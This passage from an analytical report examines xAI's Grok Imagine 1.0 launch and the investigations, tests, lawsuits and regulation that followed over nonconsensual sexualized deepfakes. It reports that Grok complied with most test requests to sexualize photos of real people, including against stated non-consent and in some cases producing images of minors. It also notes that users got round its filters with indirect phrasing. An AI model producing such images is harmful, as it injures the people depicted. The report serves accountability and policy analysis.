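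None of the eight describes a safeguard specific to version 1.0 either, and xAI had announced none. Only Social Media Today, eWeek, TechSpot and The American Bazaar described the January restrictions that still applied, and they did not say which of those restrictions covered video.

### Errors in the coverage

Social Media Today correctly reported that several countries had banned Grok, but it did not mention that all three national bans had ended, the last of them the day before the launch. The Batch, writing weeks later, also left this out. The bans by Malaysia, Indonesia and the Philippines were current news when PBS reported them in January. By February they still showed how governments had reacted, but they no longer affected where people could use the new product.

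The articles also differ on who could use the tool. Social Media Today referred to a "paying X user", but The American Bazaar cited a post in which the @Grok account said the tool was free for "Basic and Premium users", with extra features for Premium. Dogra wrote that version 1.0 required SuperGrok, a plan costing 700 rupees a month, after a free week for which users had to enter billing details.

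Dogra's description fits the advertised 10-second upgrade better than it fits the whole tool, since free users could still make shorter clips. The American Bazaar's source is weak because the chatbot writes most of that account's posts. Social Media Today probably assumed the January limit on X applied to all of Grok Imagine. Readers who believed that would have thought xAI had payment details for everyone making videos.

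Business Today's claim that the model beat OpenAI's Sora and Google's Veo on speed and cost is mostly correct. The evidence that it was faster than Veo is xAI's own test, but xAI accessed both rivals through their makers' own interfaces, so no outside service slowed them down. Business Today wrongly said that xAI launched the API "alongside" version 1.0, when the API came out five days earlier.

TechSpot was too skeptical of xAI's performance and price comparisons. It attributed them to "internal benchmarks", but xAI had taken the quality scores from independent rankings by Artificial Analysis and LMArena.

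TechSpot also wrote that Grok Imagine gained the ability to make explicit images "late last year", although Ticong had reported on the sexual output in August 2025. The later date makes that output look like a recent mistake.

Several articles described the January images in terms that the counts don't support. eWeek wrote of "millions of nonconsensual sexual images". *After Rampant AI-Powered Abuse* described the Times's estimate of 1.8 million sexualized images of women as "1.8 million deepfake sexual images", and the 23,000 images that appeared to show children as "deepfake porn". The counts could include invented people and pictures without nudity, so TechSpot's phrase, "revealing pictures", was more accurate. The criticism in the most critical articles did not depend on the exaggeration, because even the cautious estimates indicate abuse on an enormous scale.

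### Whether the launch showed disregard

The argument against xAI is that a company that took the investigations seriously would have waited. xAI controlled the launch date and knew that authorities on two continents were investigating whether it had released image tools without adequate protections. It then promoted a tool that was better at animating photos, announced no new safeguards, and advertised the number of videos made during the same weeks in which users were digitally undressing strangers.

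The launch's overlap with the investigations proves little on its own, because it was almost unavoidable. The Paris prosecutor took up the deepfakes on January 2 and was still trying to bring xAI into the case in May. Anything xAI released in those four months would have come out during at least one investigation, and the company released things often. LatestLY's *Elon Musk Claims xAI’s Grok Imagine 1.0 Generates More Images and Videos* (2026) reported on January 30 that Musk promised "rapid improvements" to Grok Imagine every week.

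Gizmodo's *Elon Musk’s xAI Just Raised $20 Billion* had already described a similar coincidence differently, calling xAI's funding announcement in early January "conveniently timed". That phrase suggests xAI was trying to change the subject, while "odd" suggests it chose a bad moment. Neither article offers evidence of how xAI picked the date.

There is good evidence that the upgrade itself was not a response to the investigations. On November 13, 2025, more than a month before the surge of sexualized images, Musk wrote that 15-second videos and "much improved sound" were "coming by next week". A week later, an early tester posted a 15-second clip and said users would soon choose between lengths of 6, 10, 12 or 15 seconds, according to IBTimes UK's *Grok Imagine Unveils 15-sec Clips As A Tester Posts Game-Like Scenes* (2025).

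The rollout was also gradual. Some users had 10-second clips by January 22. Akbar (2026), in *Grok Imagine Upgraded 10-Second Videos with Advanced Audio*, reported on January 29 that a few users had received them at random before Musk announced the change, and that xAI planned a wider release "in the coming days". By January 30 Musk had said that Grok Imagine had reached version 1.0. On February 2 he posted that the version was "now in wide release", which fits the last stage of a rollout better than a sudden launch.

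This makes it unlikely that xAI built or released the product as a show of defiance, but it does not show that xAI had a fixed schedule. Musk said "next week," but most users waited more than two months and then got 10-second videos instead of 15-second ones. Most of the first delay came before the scandal, so the investigations can't explain it. If xAI could delay the release that long for other reasons, it could also have delayed it to test the safeguards.

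The order of events gives only limited support to a more favorable account of the launch, in which xAI first dealt with the problem and regained the trust of the countries that had blocked Grok. X announced restrictions on January 14, and *Musk's xAI curbs sexually explicit image generation in Grok* (Kapoor, 2026) described them as measures to rein in spicy mode. But PBS reported that the standalone tool could still generate explicit images. Malaysia and Indonesia were also still blocking Grok when the 10-second clips began to appear.

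Some product coverage barely mentioned the blocks. Akbar's article, published in Jakarta, explained how to use the new feature and mentioned Malaysia's restriction, which had ended, but not Indonesia's, which was still in force.

Commercial pressure could explain the launch date even if xAI was neither acting in defiance nor following a careful safety plan. In the undated article *xAI Invests in Grok's Visual Generation Capabilities to Exploit Competitor Gap*, Kay and Wayt cite people familiar with the project who said that xAI was concentrating on images and video because OpenAI and Anthropic had left an opening there. A company in that position has a reason to ship a feature as soon as it works, and it can do so while giving too little thought to the people in the photos.

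xAI could reasonably have been expected to check before release whether the new model could turn a photo of a real person into a sexual video, though not to hold back every release until all the investigations had ended, which could take years. The check need not have taken long, since The Verge's reporter had found the equivalent flaw in the first version on the first attempt. xAI also had time for other kinds of testing. Its API announcement describes "multiple rounds of close partner feedback" on the video models, but the only lessons it mentions concern quality, speed and cost.

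Internal documents could settle most of the dispute. A release plan from before late December would show whether xAI moved the date after the scandal began. Test results from January would show whether the company tested the tool by trying to make sexual videos from photos of real people, and how often the filters blocked those attempts. Messages between managers might show that someone proposed a delay and why others rejected it.

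Some of these records may exist. Fortune reported that on January 8 the European Commission ordered X to preserve all internal documents and data related to Grok. The order was addressed to X, but the most useful documents would probably be at xAI, which built the model. None of the material described above has become public.

The closest available evidence of disregard is the Canadian privacy commissioner's finding that X Corp. did not add Grok Imagine to its privacy assessment until March 2026, at least four weeks after the launch of version 1.0. The finding covers only X Corp. and privacy risks, so xAI may have run tests that it never disclosed. It is still stronger evidence than the launch date, because it shows that X Corp. let the product expand before completing a basic check of its risks.

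## How the safeguards performed after release

On February 3, the day after Grok Imagine 1.0 launched, Reuters reported in *Despite new curbs, Elon Musk’s Grok at times produces sexualized images* that Grok was still sexualizing photos of real people, even when users said the person had not consented. Its reporters tested the chatbot after X announced its January restrictions but before February 2, so the results show how well the protections worked shortly before the launch.

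### The Reuters test

Nine reporters, six men and three women in the United States and Britain, uploaded photos of themselves and one another fully clothed. They asked Grok to show the person in sexually provocative or humiliating poses. They also gave Grok made-up stories in which the person was a friend, colleague or stranger who had not agreed to the edit. In some stories the person was also shy, self-conscious about their body or a victim of abuse.

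In the first round, from January 14 to 16, Grok produced sexualized images for 45 of 55 requests, or 82 percent, according to The Independent's *Grok generates sexualised images even when told subjects don’t consent*. In 31 of those cases, the reporters had warned Grok that the person was particularly vulnerable. In 17, they had said they would use the images to degrade the person. In the second round, on January 27 and 28, Grok produced sexualized images for 29 of 43 requests, or 67 percent.

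Reuters could not determine why the rate fell. Even if nothing had changed, chance would produce a difference that large about one time in ten. The second round is the better test of the January restrictions, because xAI may still have been introducing them during the first. The companies' lawyers later wrote that worldwide safeguards on pictures of real people in revealing clothing were in place by January 20, but two-thirds of the reporters' requests still worked a week after that date.

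These requests should have been easy to refuse because the user had said the person did not consent. When the reporters sent the same or nearly the same requests to OpenAI's ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Meta's Llama, all three declined every time, usually with a warning about consent.

Some of Grok's failures to produce a sexualized image may not have been refusals. Irish Examiner's *Grok still produces sexualized images* reports that 24 requests across both rounds did not yield a sexualized image of the person, but Grok called only seven of them inappropriate. For the others, it did not respond, gave a generic error message or made a picture of someone else, apparently a person it had invented.

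The reporters found that the public @Grok account on X was posting fewer sexualized images than before. Their test, however, used what Reuters called the Grok chatbot, which could mean the app, the website or the chat window on X. xAI repeatedly sent its standard reply, "Legacy Media Lies", and neither xAI nor X said whether it had changed the software between the two rounds.

The reporters were looking for failures, so the 67 percent figure doesn't measure how often Grok sexualized photos in ordinary use. They did not ask for full nudity or explicit sex acts, and Grok did not produce any. The published results also don't separate pictures of men from pictures of women. Two-thirds of the reporters were men, so if xAI designed its filters mainly around the abuse of women, the Reuters test could overstate how often Grok would have sexualized a woman's photo. Engadget's *Grok, which maybe stopped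 undressing women without their consent, still undresses men* (2026) concluded that the changes had stopped some of the more obvious requests but users could still get around them.

### Sexualized images on X in February and March

The largest study of what happened after the launch is by Fontana and colleagues at Delft University of Technology, who measured how often @Grok made sexualized images of real people in public threads. In late 2025 they had asked X for data under the DSA, which lets researchers request publicly available data from very large platforms, but X declined. So they set up ten accounts that opened @Grok's page of replies at random times of day and saved the latest conversations, about 20 at a time. They acknowledge that this probably broke X's rules.

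Between February 19 and March 27, 2026, they collected 2,039,067 conversations. @Grok had made an image in 51,477 of them, and the researchers could still retrieve the images for 50,041. They looked for abuse in three steps:

1. An AI model that reads both text and pictures, Qwen3.5, judged whether the user had asked for a sexualized image of a real person. It also compared the original photo with the result to judge whether Grok had complied. It answered yes to both questions for 2,643 conversations.
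2. One person checked all 2,643 and confirmed 1,526 of them, or 58 percent.
3. One person then sorted the cases by the users' wording, the study's proxy for consent. Users wrote about themselves in 57 cases and about someone else in 1,469.

The 1,526 confirmed cases are 3.05 percent of the 50,041 conversations. Excluding the 57 cases in which the user may have consented lowers the share to 2.94 percent.

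The study included only conversations in which @Grok made an image, so neither percentage measures how often the safeguards failed. The 1,526 successful requests could have come from 2,000 attempts, in which case the filters stopped fewer than a quarter, or from 100,000, in which case they stopped more than 98 percent. The Reuters test measured how often requests succeeded but not how often users made them.

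The abuse continued throughout the five weeks. The share was in the low single digits on most days, but it rose above 4 percent on several and slightly above 6 percent on one. Confirmed cases averaged about 41 a day, but the true number must have been higher because the researchers saw only a sample of @Grok's posts.

In the last week of December, about half of @Grok's images had shown someone in revealing clothing. That figure is not directly comparable to the 3 percent, because the earlier counts included invented people and the Delft study counted only images that users had asked Grok to sexualize. Fontana and colleagues began collecting data a month after the restrictions and do not claim that the abuse had increased or decreased. But the gap is so large that different definitions are unlikely to explain all of it, and both Reuters and AI Forensics had already noticed a decline on X in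 January.

### What users asked for and whom they targeted

The most common requests in the confirmed cases were to make clothing more revealing (60 percent), change the person into a sexualized outfit (54 percent) and remove clothing or show more of the body (42 percent). Three-quarters of the conversations combined at least two types of change. Only 5 percent involved swimwear, the request most closely associated with the January abuse and one X had specifically promised to block. xAI's filters may have caught this best-known request and missed others with a similar result, but the researchers had no January data for comparison.

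Fontana and colleagues recommend that platforms check the whole conversation, including the original photo and the finished picture, before publishing the result, to catch harmful edits requested in harmless-looking words.

The 1,526 cases came from 839 users, about 4 percent of everyone in the sample who had requested an image.

| Users | Number | Confirmed cases | Share of cases |
|---|---|---|---|
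| One case each | 669 | 669 | 43.8% |
| Two or more cases | 170 | 857 | 56.2% |
| The nine most active (also counted in the row above) | 9 | 309 | 20.3% |

Those nine people averaged 34 cases each. X had promised in January to punish users who made illegal content with Grok. Some of these pictures may have been legal, but X could have cut the number of cases by a fifth by stopping nine accounts. The table probably understates how much of the abuse came from repeat users, because someone with one case in the sample may have had others outside it.

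About 86 percent of the cases involved a single target. Of all the people targeted, 80.9 percent appeared to be women or girls, whom the study calls "feminine-presenting", and 19.1 percent appeared to be men or boys. The researchers classified 25.1 percent as content creators, 23.9 percent as celebrities and 22.7 percent as private individuals. Musk was among the public figures users targeted most often.

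The figures for gender are much more reliable than those for public role. Two people checked samples of the AI model's labels and found that it was right about apparent gender 99.5 percent of the time but about public role only 52 percent of the time. The reviewers often disagreed about who was a private individual and who was a content creator, which is hard to determine from a picture and an X profile. The true share of private individuals could be higher or lower than the estimate. Fontana and colleagues call it conservative because some people in other categories may also have been private, but the model could also have labeled content creators as private individuals.

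The overall prevalence is also uncertain because only one person did the main review, which the team decided on so that fewer people would have to look at disturbing material. Three people who labeled a smaller sample sometimes disagreed, so another reviewer might have confirmed more or fewer than 1,526 cases.

The researchers considered missed cases rare because the AI model had caught about 98 percent of the positive examples in a test on 200 conversations. But the model had already flagged half of those conversations. In the full data set, it left about 47,400 conversations unflagged. If one in a hundred of those was a missed case, there would be about 470 more cases, and the prevalence would rise from 3 to 4 percent.

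The study also leaves out the 1,436 conversations whose images had disappeared. X may have removed some of these images for breaking its rules. Even if each of these conversations had contained a sexualized image of a real person, the prevalence would have been below 6 percent.

### The March limits on Grok Imagine

xAI ended free access to Grok Imagine around March 20. Musk had said it would last for a limited time, LatestLY reported. Paying customers also reported on Reddit that their quotas had been cut by up to 80 percent, leaving about ten videos every eight hours, according to CTech. Some blamed deepfakes and recent lawsuits, while others thought xAI wanted more subscription revenue. The @Grok account described the problem as a glitch and promised fixes, but xAI made no official statement beyond the chatbot's replies.

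Since January, @Grok had required a subscription to make images, so if that limit worked, all 839 users in the Delft study were paying customers. The paywall may have deterred others, but it did not stop these users, and the most active ones returned repeatedly. The new quotas also offered little protection to an individual victim, because they allowed ten videos every eight hours, or 30 a day, and a single video can do serious harm.

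The March change extended the paywall to the standalone app. No published data show how much abuse this prevented, because outsiders cannot see what people make in the app.

### Tests of video

In a test in January, more than two weeks before the launch, Guardian journalists turned photos of fully clothed women into short videos of them undressing to bikinis, and posted them on X without any sign of moderation. This was two days after X's announcement about real people in revealing clothing. The Dutch foundation Offlimits submitted the Guardian's article to the Amsterdam District Court.

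In its own test on March 9, the foundation uploaded a photo of a real person and got Grok to make a sexualized video in which the person's face was recognizable. Grok did not check whether the person had consented. Three days earlier, the companies' lawyers had written that their clients "categorically reject any suggestion" that Grok permitted nonconsensual intimate images of real people.

The lawyers answered that they had repeated the foundation's prompts and that the chat window on X had refused them. Both accounts could be true, since the foundation may have used the app or the website, xAI may have since fixed the flaw, or the same request may work only some of the time. But a refusal in one version of Grok doesn't show that the others were safe, and the judge found the lawyers' answer insufficient.

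Offlimits also submitted pictures of an invented girl whom it described as about 14. The judge considered one of them clearly sexualized but could not establish the girl's age, and left open whether it was illegal. The companies said they had not tested requests that mentioned underage people because such requests are prohibited. The judge pointed out that this was inconsistent with their claim that Grok could not generate CSAM.

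Golunova (2026), in *The Amsterdam District Court issued an immediate ban on Grok-generated sexual deepfakes*, emphasizes that the companies had failed to show that their measures worked. That is a fair standard for a company that claims its product cannot do something, since a single video disproves the claim. Offlimits's video is much weaker evidence of how often the safeguards failed, because the judgment does not report how many attempts Offlimits made.

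### What Wired found in June

In April, NBC News found dozens of nonconsensual sexualized images that users had shared publicly on X during the previous month, according to NewsX. X's safety team restated its rules, which prohibit users from making nonconsensual explicit deepfakes and from using X's tools to undress real people, but gave no measure of how well the filters enforced them.

In June, Wired reported on hundreds of public Grok Imagine links on xAI's own site, grok.com. It found that dozens led to sexualized images and videos of real women who had not consented, including celebrities and a member of Congress. Some showed full nudity or sexual acts. IBTimes UK reported that some were obviously artificial but others looked real. One video on X showed Ashley St. Clair, who was already suing xAI, dancing in a bikini.

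Grok.com did not show when users had made the items, so some could have dated from before the January restrictions. Any older items would not show that the filters had failed, but xAI had still failed to remove them from its own website. xAI removed the material after Wired asked about it, and X took down the corresponding posts. AI Forensics had studied publicly accessible Grok links in January, so xAI had good reason to search for such material months earlier.

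Wired also found fully explicit videos of women who appeared to be invented. These went beyond the upper-body nudity Musk had said Grok should allow, which suggests xAI either had changed its standard or was not enforcing it.

Researchers told Wired that filters added since January appeared to have reduced "undressing" content involving real people, and fewer such images were appearing on X. Users of Reddit and deepfake forums complained that the moderation had become stricter. People who got past it often described what they wanted indirectly, without explicit terms.

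Social Media Today interpreted the findings differently, writing that xAI "seems to have simply restricted access" instead of improving the safeguards. This goes too far, because the paywall can't explain why paying users were complaining about stricter filters, or why the share of revealing images had fallen so sharply by mid-January. The article's argument that no company can anticipate every way of phrasing a request is more convincing.

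Rival products faced the same problem but usually handled it better. ChatGPT, Meta AI and Anthropic's Claude refused the requests that Wired tried. Gemini, which had refused every request in the Reuters test, rejected one request but eventually produced an image of a celebrity in another case. Henry Ajder, the deepfake researcher who had criticized the January paywall, said xAI had made some changes but Grok still fell short of other mainstream tools.

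### Whether the tests apply to version 1.0

Most of this evidence concerns still pictures, and none of the reports identifies the video model that users or testers had used.

| Test | What it examined | Connection to Grok Imagine 1.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Reuters, January | Still pictures from the chatbot | Before the wide release |
| The Guardian, January | Videos made from photos | Before the wide release |
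| Fontana and colleagues, February–March | Images that @Grok posted on X | After the release, but not a test of video |
| Offlimits, March | A video made from a photo, and pictures of an invented girl | Probably used version 1.0 for the video |
| NBC News, April | Material shared on X | Model not identified |
| Wired, June | Pictures and videos on grok.com | Creation dates and models unknown |

The video that Offlimits made is the closest to direct evidence. The foundation probably used version 1.0, because that model had been in wide release for five weeks and its successor did not fully launch until June. The test shows that the safeguards could fail on the function most closely connected to the January abuse, animating a photo of a real person.

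The tests in the table do not show whether version 1.0 was safer or more dangerous than the software it replaced. To find out, testers would have to try the same requests on both versions, using photos of consenting people, and count the refusals. They would also have to test the app, the website and X separately, because xAI had often protected one and not another. None of the tests examined the API.

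### The company's account since June

Most of the information that emerged in the second half of 2026 came from xAI and from lawsuits. *xAI sues Grok user for generating nonconsensual sexualized deepfakes* (Moon, 2026) reported that xAI sued a man in July, accusing him of using Grok to make sexualized images of adults and children. xAI blames the user, but its case also relies on Grok having made the images.

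In November, after Oregon and Virginia had sued SpaceX, the company said it had "acted promptly to tighten its protections" when people misused Grok Imagine earlier in the year. According to *X Seems Legitimately Shaken by These Child Sex Allegations* (Dupré, 2026), the company said the protections were designed to refuse any request for explicit images of minors or real people. They may not cover bikini edits of adults like those in the Reuters test.

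The company also said that people who try to make such images of children should be prosecuted. Prosecution depends partly on the reports that xAI sends to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children. Dupré reported that the center has said more than 90 percent of xAI's tips are useless because they leave out key information.

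## What regulators, courts and lawmakers did by December 2026

By early December 2026, ten months after the launch, Canada's privacy commissioner was the only regulator known to have finished an investigation into Grok's sexualized images. He found that X Corp. and xAI had broken the law, but he had no power to order them to change anything. The Amsterdam District Court had imposed an immediate ban on sexual deepfakes made with Grok, but only in an interim judgment.

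| Authority | Latest known step | Outcome by early December |
|---|---|---|
| Irish Data Protection Commission | Opened its investigation on February 17 | None published |
| Paris prosecutor | Asked judges in May to bring xAI into the case | None published |
| Privacy Commissioner of Canada | Published findings on June 11 | Violations found; companies must still prove their fixes work |
| Ofcom | Narrowed its case on October 14 | No findings yet |
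| ICO | Opened its investigations on February 3 | None published |
| California attorney general | Sent a cease and desist letter on January 16 | None published |
| European Commission | Opened its case on January 26 | No decision |

### Ireland and France

The Irish Data Protection Commission enforces the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) against X, which has its EU base in Ireland. According to a commission statement quoted in Privacy International's *Collateral Damage*, the commission is investigating whether X followed the basic principles for handling personal data, had a legal basis for using people's photos, built data protection into its design, and assessed the risks as the GDPR requires. The article describes xAI as the target, but the statement names only X's Irish company.

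The question about risk assessment could be awkward for X, because X Corp.'s privacy assessment did not cover Grok Imagine until March 2026, though the Irish company may have done its own assessment.

Irish police investigations involving Grok rose from 200 in January to 244 by March 3. About half of the 244 concerned child sexual abuse material, so the original 200 probably included images of adults too, although early reports described them all as child abuse cases.

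In March, Paris prosecutors suspected that Musk had encouraged the deepfake controversy to inflate X's value, according to a Le Monde article cited in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026). X had reported record engagement in early January, but prosecutors would need other evidence of what Musk intended. He did not appear for his voluntary interview in Paris on April 20, and the prosecutor's office said that his absence would not stop the investigation.

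### The Canadian findings

The Privacy Commissioner of Canada, Philippe Dufresne, had to decide who was using the victims' personal information. The companies argued that the user was, because the user chose the photo and typed the request. They also argued that they did not need anyone's consent because people used the tools for "personal" and "artistic" purposes.

Dufresne rejected this because the companies stated in their own privacy policies that they collected what users entered and what Grok produced, and because they had built and hosted the tool and earned money from it. He also concluded that ordinary consent would not be enough and that the companies needed express consent from the people pictured, since sexualized deepfakes are sensitive, can do serious harm, and are not something a person would expect when posting a vacation photo. The companies had no process for getting that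 consent.

He then considered whether a reasonable person would find the companies' purpose appropriate, weighing the harm to privacy against the benefits and asking whether a less intrusive product was possible. He accepted that image and video generation was a legitimate business, but he thought that a tool that allowed nonconsensual sexualized deepfakes was not, and that the companies could have avoided building one by adding strong safeguards before launch.

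Dufresne said that if the companies couldn't check consent, they had to stop the software from making such images at all. He acknowledged that verifying the consent of every person in every photo might be impractical on a social network, but said the companies had created that difficulty themselves.

His claim that they could have done so "at a comparable cost" is less well supported, since he gave no cost figures. But three rival chatbots refused Reuters' requests in January, which suggests that much better protection was possible.

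Dufresne was not convinced by the later fixes either. X Corp. told him in March that its measures had cut "unwanted sexual content violations by Grok" by about half, but gave no baseline figure. The Center for Countering Digital Hate had estimated roughly 270,000 sexualized images a day at the peak, and half of that would still be about 135,000. AI Forensics had measured a much steeper fall on X by mid-January, so the company was probably counting something else or starting from a later date. xAI gave no measure of how well its fixes worked in the standalone app.

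In response to Dufresne's preliminary findings, xAI said it had also improved its detection of minors and of requests to remove clothing, and was testing a system that would consider the context of a request. Dufresne welcomed this work but noted that the companies promised only to improve over time. He found the complaints justified and still unresolved.

He recommended that the companies suspend Grok Imagine on all their products until they could show that the safeguards were sufficient. They refused, saying that a suspension was not warranted. They accepted his other recommendations, which included:

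- a yearly audit by an independent outside party, with statistics on how well the safeguards work
- evidence that they regularly look for sexualized deepfakes, and not only after a scandal
- a formal process for finding privacy problems in new products

They also promised quarterly reports. Some of the commitments had a six-month deadline, which would fall around December 11.

They faced no penalty for refusing. *Privacy Commissioner of Canada investigation into the Grok chatbot and sexualized deepfakes* (Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada, 2026) used the case to argue that the commissioner should be able to issue orders and fines. The day before, the government had introduced a bill with safety requirements for social media and AI chatbots.

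The findings could still influence other cases. Samra, a lawyer at Gowling WLG, reads them as a warning that developers may be held responsible for harmful uses they could have foreseen, even if they never intended them.

### Ofcom and the other open cases

On February 17, Ofcom announced a "behavioural audit" of X and of Grok on X, according to Digital Policy Alert, a database of technology regulation. Ofcom's researchers planned to test both in February and March using Ofcom-controlled accounts and devices. Grok Imagine 1.0 was in wide release by then, so the audit may contain evidence about the new version, at least within X. Ofcom did not include the results in its October update.

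In that update, Ofcom reported that some X users who had not proved they were adults could still see age-restricted pornography under certain conditions. The problem was not directly related to the reports about Grok, and X fixed it at once. Ofcom then set aside the question of whether X had broken its duties to protect children from harmful content, without deciding it, to concentrate on illegal content. It kept the part of the case that covers nonconsensual intimate images and CSAM.

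Ofcom was still gathering evidence in its investigation into X and had not yet said whether it had grounds for a provisional finding. It aimed to publish another update before the end of the year. The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026) made a decision sound closer than it was by reporting that the investigation had entered a new phase in which Ofcom would decide whether X had met its duties.

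Katten's *Ofcom's investigations into AI platforms* explains that the Online Safety Act treats AI-generated content that users share on a platform like content made by a person. xAI told the Canadian commissioner that @Grok is "in many ways" like any other user account on X, which would make it difficult for X to argue that it isn't responsible for what xAI's chatbot posts.

Ofcom has acknowledged that its powers are slow. In *Online Safety Act*, an October 6 letter to a House of Lords committee, Griffiths (2026) explained that even a temporary court order against a platform requires about as much evidence as a full one. Griffiths, who runs Ofcom's online safety group, suggested that lawmakers consider letting Ofcom order temporary action itself in urgent cases. Such a power could have been useful in the first week of January, when @Grok was posting thousands of sexualized images an hour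 and Ofcom was waiting for X's explanation.

The European Commission had still not reached a decision on December 3, more than ten months after it opened its case. Vergnolle writes that European regulators face intense pressure from the US administration to enforce the DSA less strictly. There is no public evidence that this pressure has delayed the decision on Grok.

### Lawsuits by the people pictured

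Several people have sued over images of themselves. Ashley St. Clair sued xAI in a New York state court on January 15, after reporting that users had made sexualized images from her photos, including one from her childhood.

Three teenagers from Tennessee sued xAI on March 16 because a Grok user had turned pictures of them into child sexual abuse images without their knowledge. The images of one teenager were made from high school yearbook and homecoming photos and then spread online, Dupré reported. The teenagers want damages and an immediate order barring Grok from producing such images.

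In Britain, the Labour MP Jess Asato sued on June 3 for misuse of private information, a claim that does not require proof that anyone bought or used a defective product.

Some plaintiffs in cases about AI-generated sexual images want courts to treat the generator like any other unsafe product. A maker that left out reasonable protections would then be liable as soon as its software made the image, even if someone made it in the standalone app and never posted it.

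The main objection is that someone else decided to commit the abuse. This is a much better defense for the company if the user spent days looking for a way past strong filters than if a short request under a photo was enough, because the company could easily have foreseen such simple misuse.

Vergnolle cites a lawsuit, reported in September, that accuses xAI of training Grok on CSAM. If true, this would be far more serious than a failed filter, because xAI itself would have used illegal material. Nobody has proved the allegation in court, and sexual images of children in Grok's output would not prove it, since a model can combine what it learned from ordinary pictures of children and from adult pornography.

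### Consumer protection suits

Baltimore sued xAI on March 25, alleging that it violated consumer protection law. Virginia and Oregon filed similar suits on November 23 against SpaceX, X and SpaceXSI (formerly xAI). Rankin (2026), in *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualized images*, reported that both states relied heavily on investigations by news outlets.

One of Virginia's two main arguments is that the companies deliberately used weak safeguards to attract users to a chatbot that was behind its rivals. "Weak safeguards were not a failure but a feature," Attorney General Jay Jones wrote. He cites the marketing of spicy mode and Grok's published system prompts, the standing instructions that guide its answers. These told Grok to "assume good intent" and not to assume that words such as "teenage" or "girl" necessarily meant someone was underage.

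The company wrote and published the prompts, so they are good evidence of its general approach, but they are weaker evidence about Grok Imagine, whose image filters may have worked separately from the chatbot's instructions.

Virginia also argues that X misled consumers in January when it announced that it had stopped Grok from editing real people into revealing clothes. Jones calls the statements "false, deceptive or misleading" because people could still make such images in the standalone app and on the website. He alleges that users openly traded ways around the filters and that the companies were slow to respond.

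This argument avoids the uncertainty over whether a bikini edit counts as an intimate image. X had promised to prevent such edits, so Virginia can argue that X deceived the public even if the pictures were legal.

X's best defense is probably the wording of its announcement. X said it had introduced measures for the @Grok account, but did not claim that they were perfect or that they covered the app. However, the Delft researchers found that @Grok was still sexualizing photos of real people in February and March. X will have to explain why consumers should not have taken its statement to mean that @Grok had largely stopped doing this.

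The state is asking for $2,500 for each "willful violation", an order against further violations, and any profits the companies made from them. It plans to prove the number of violations at trial. The total fine would be negligible for SpaceX if the court counts each public statement once, but could be very large if it counts each affected consumer. Clubic's *Malgré ses promesses, Grok continue d’héberger des deepfakes sexuels non consentis* (2026) reported that SpaceX had put its legal risks from Grok at more than €460 million in its June filing. The fine would reach that amount at roughly 200,000 violations.

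SpaceXSI replied that sexual content involving minors and explicit images of real people made without their consent are "abhorrent" and have no place on X or in Grok. It said it takes action against the accounts of users who try to break its safeguards, notifies the police, and tests and adjusts its protections "as abusers change tactics" (AsiaOne, *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualised images*, 2026).

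The reply addresses the accusation that the company tolerated abuse, but not the claim about January, when X made a promise about revealing clothes as well as explicit images.

### xAI's suits against users

In July xAI took the opposite position on responsibility and sued a user. Stanciuc (2026), in *xAI’s first lawsuit against a user tests who is responsible*, reported that the company had filed a complaint against a South Carolina man in a federal court in Texas. Police had arrested him earlier in the year on charges of sexually exploiting minors. xAI alleges that he broke its terms of service by designing requests to defeat Grok's safeguards and generate CSAM. It is seeking damages and a permanent ban on his use of its products.

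It was apparently the first time an AI company had sued a user over what its own system had made. By November the company had brought at least three such suits in federal court.

If the accusations are true, these users deserve to lose. But a judge could rule that a user broke his contract with xAI and still find that xAI owed the children in the pictures a safer product. The teenagers from Tennessee are not suing as customers who broke xAI's terms of service. The suits against users could even hurt xAI's defense in other cases if the requests that produced the images turn out to have been simple.

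### Grok Imagine 1.0 and video in these cases

None of the decisions, and none of the complaints as reported, mentions Grok Imagine 1.0 by name. The Canadian commissioner names Grok Imagine, but he describes it as the model that replaced Aurora in July 2025 and mentions video only in passing. His recommendation to suspend Grok Imagine on every product would still have taken the February version offline too.

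Virginia's complaint challenges spicy mode, which began as a preset for turning pictures into video, but the reported parts of the complaint mostly concern still images and the editing tools of December 2025. SpaceXSI named Grok Imagine in its response to the suits but did not distinguish between versions or between images and video.

This doesn't protect version 1.0 from liability. A court could find Grok Imagine's design unsafe without identifying the version number, as long as the plaintiffs showed that the same flaw had harmed them.

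### The EU ban on nudification tools

On December 2, 2026, an EU ban took effect on AI systems that make nonconsensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material. Lawmakers added the ban to the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, as part of a package that delayed some of the act's other rules. Negotiators agreed on it in May, and the Council of the EU approved the final text on June 29.

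Radel-Cormann (2026), in *The 2026 revision of the AI Act*, explains its scope. It covers realistic images, video and audio that show an identifiable person's intimate parts, or show that person in sexually explicit activities. The person must have given explicit consent to the making of that material. A separate prohibition covers child pornography, with room for national exceptions such as medical or scientific uses. Radel-Cormann lists several situations in which the bans apply:

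- The system's intended purpose is to make such material.
- The system's design or functions make such material a foreseeable result that users can reproduce without significant technical changes.
- The system lacks reasonable safeguards to reliably prevent such material and to correct misuse that people have noticed or reported.
- Someone uses the system to make such material.

Michael McNamara, one of the lawmakers who led the work on the measure, called it "an outright ban on AI nudification apps" in the European Parliament's *AI Act* press release. For a general tool such as Grok Imagine, it works more like a safety requirement. *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect* (Kitson, 2026) reports that a provider can stay on the market if it has adequate technical safeguards, such as safe prompt design or abuse detection.

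If the wording makes a foreseeable result enough on its own, a model with good filters could become illegal whenever someone found a reliable way around them. The Law Society of Ireland's *EU bodies agree ban on ‘nudification’ apps* (2026) does not include this ground in its description of the May agreement. It mentions only the system's purpose, missing safety measures and the conduct of those who use it. The European Parliament's March press release, *Artificial Intelligence Act*, also shows that members wanted to exempt systems with effective safety measures. Most cases against general tools will therefore probably depend on the quality of their safeguards.

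SpaceXSI could hardly argue that it did not foresee the misuse of Grok. It would have to show that its protections work reliably, and the Canadian commissioner said in June that it had not done so. The public independent tests also date from June or earlier, so they don't show whether Grok met that standard in December.

The ban applies to a system that a company puts on the market, whether or not anyone posts the results, so it can cover the standalone app and the API, which the EU's DSA case does not. The maximum fine is €35 million or 7 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to Goodwin's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026). The DSA's maximum is 6 percent of turnover.

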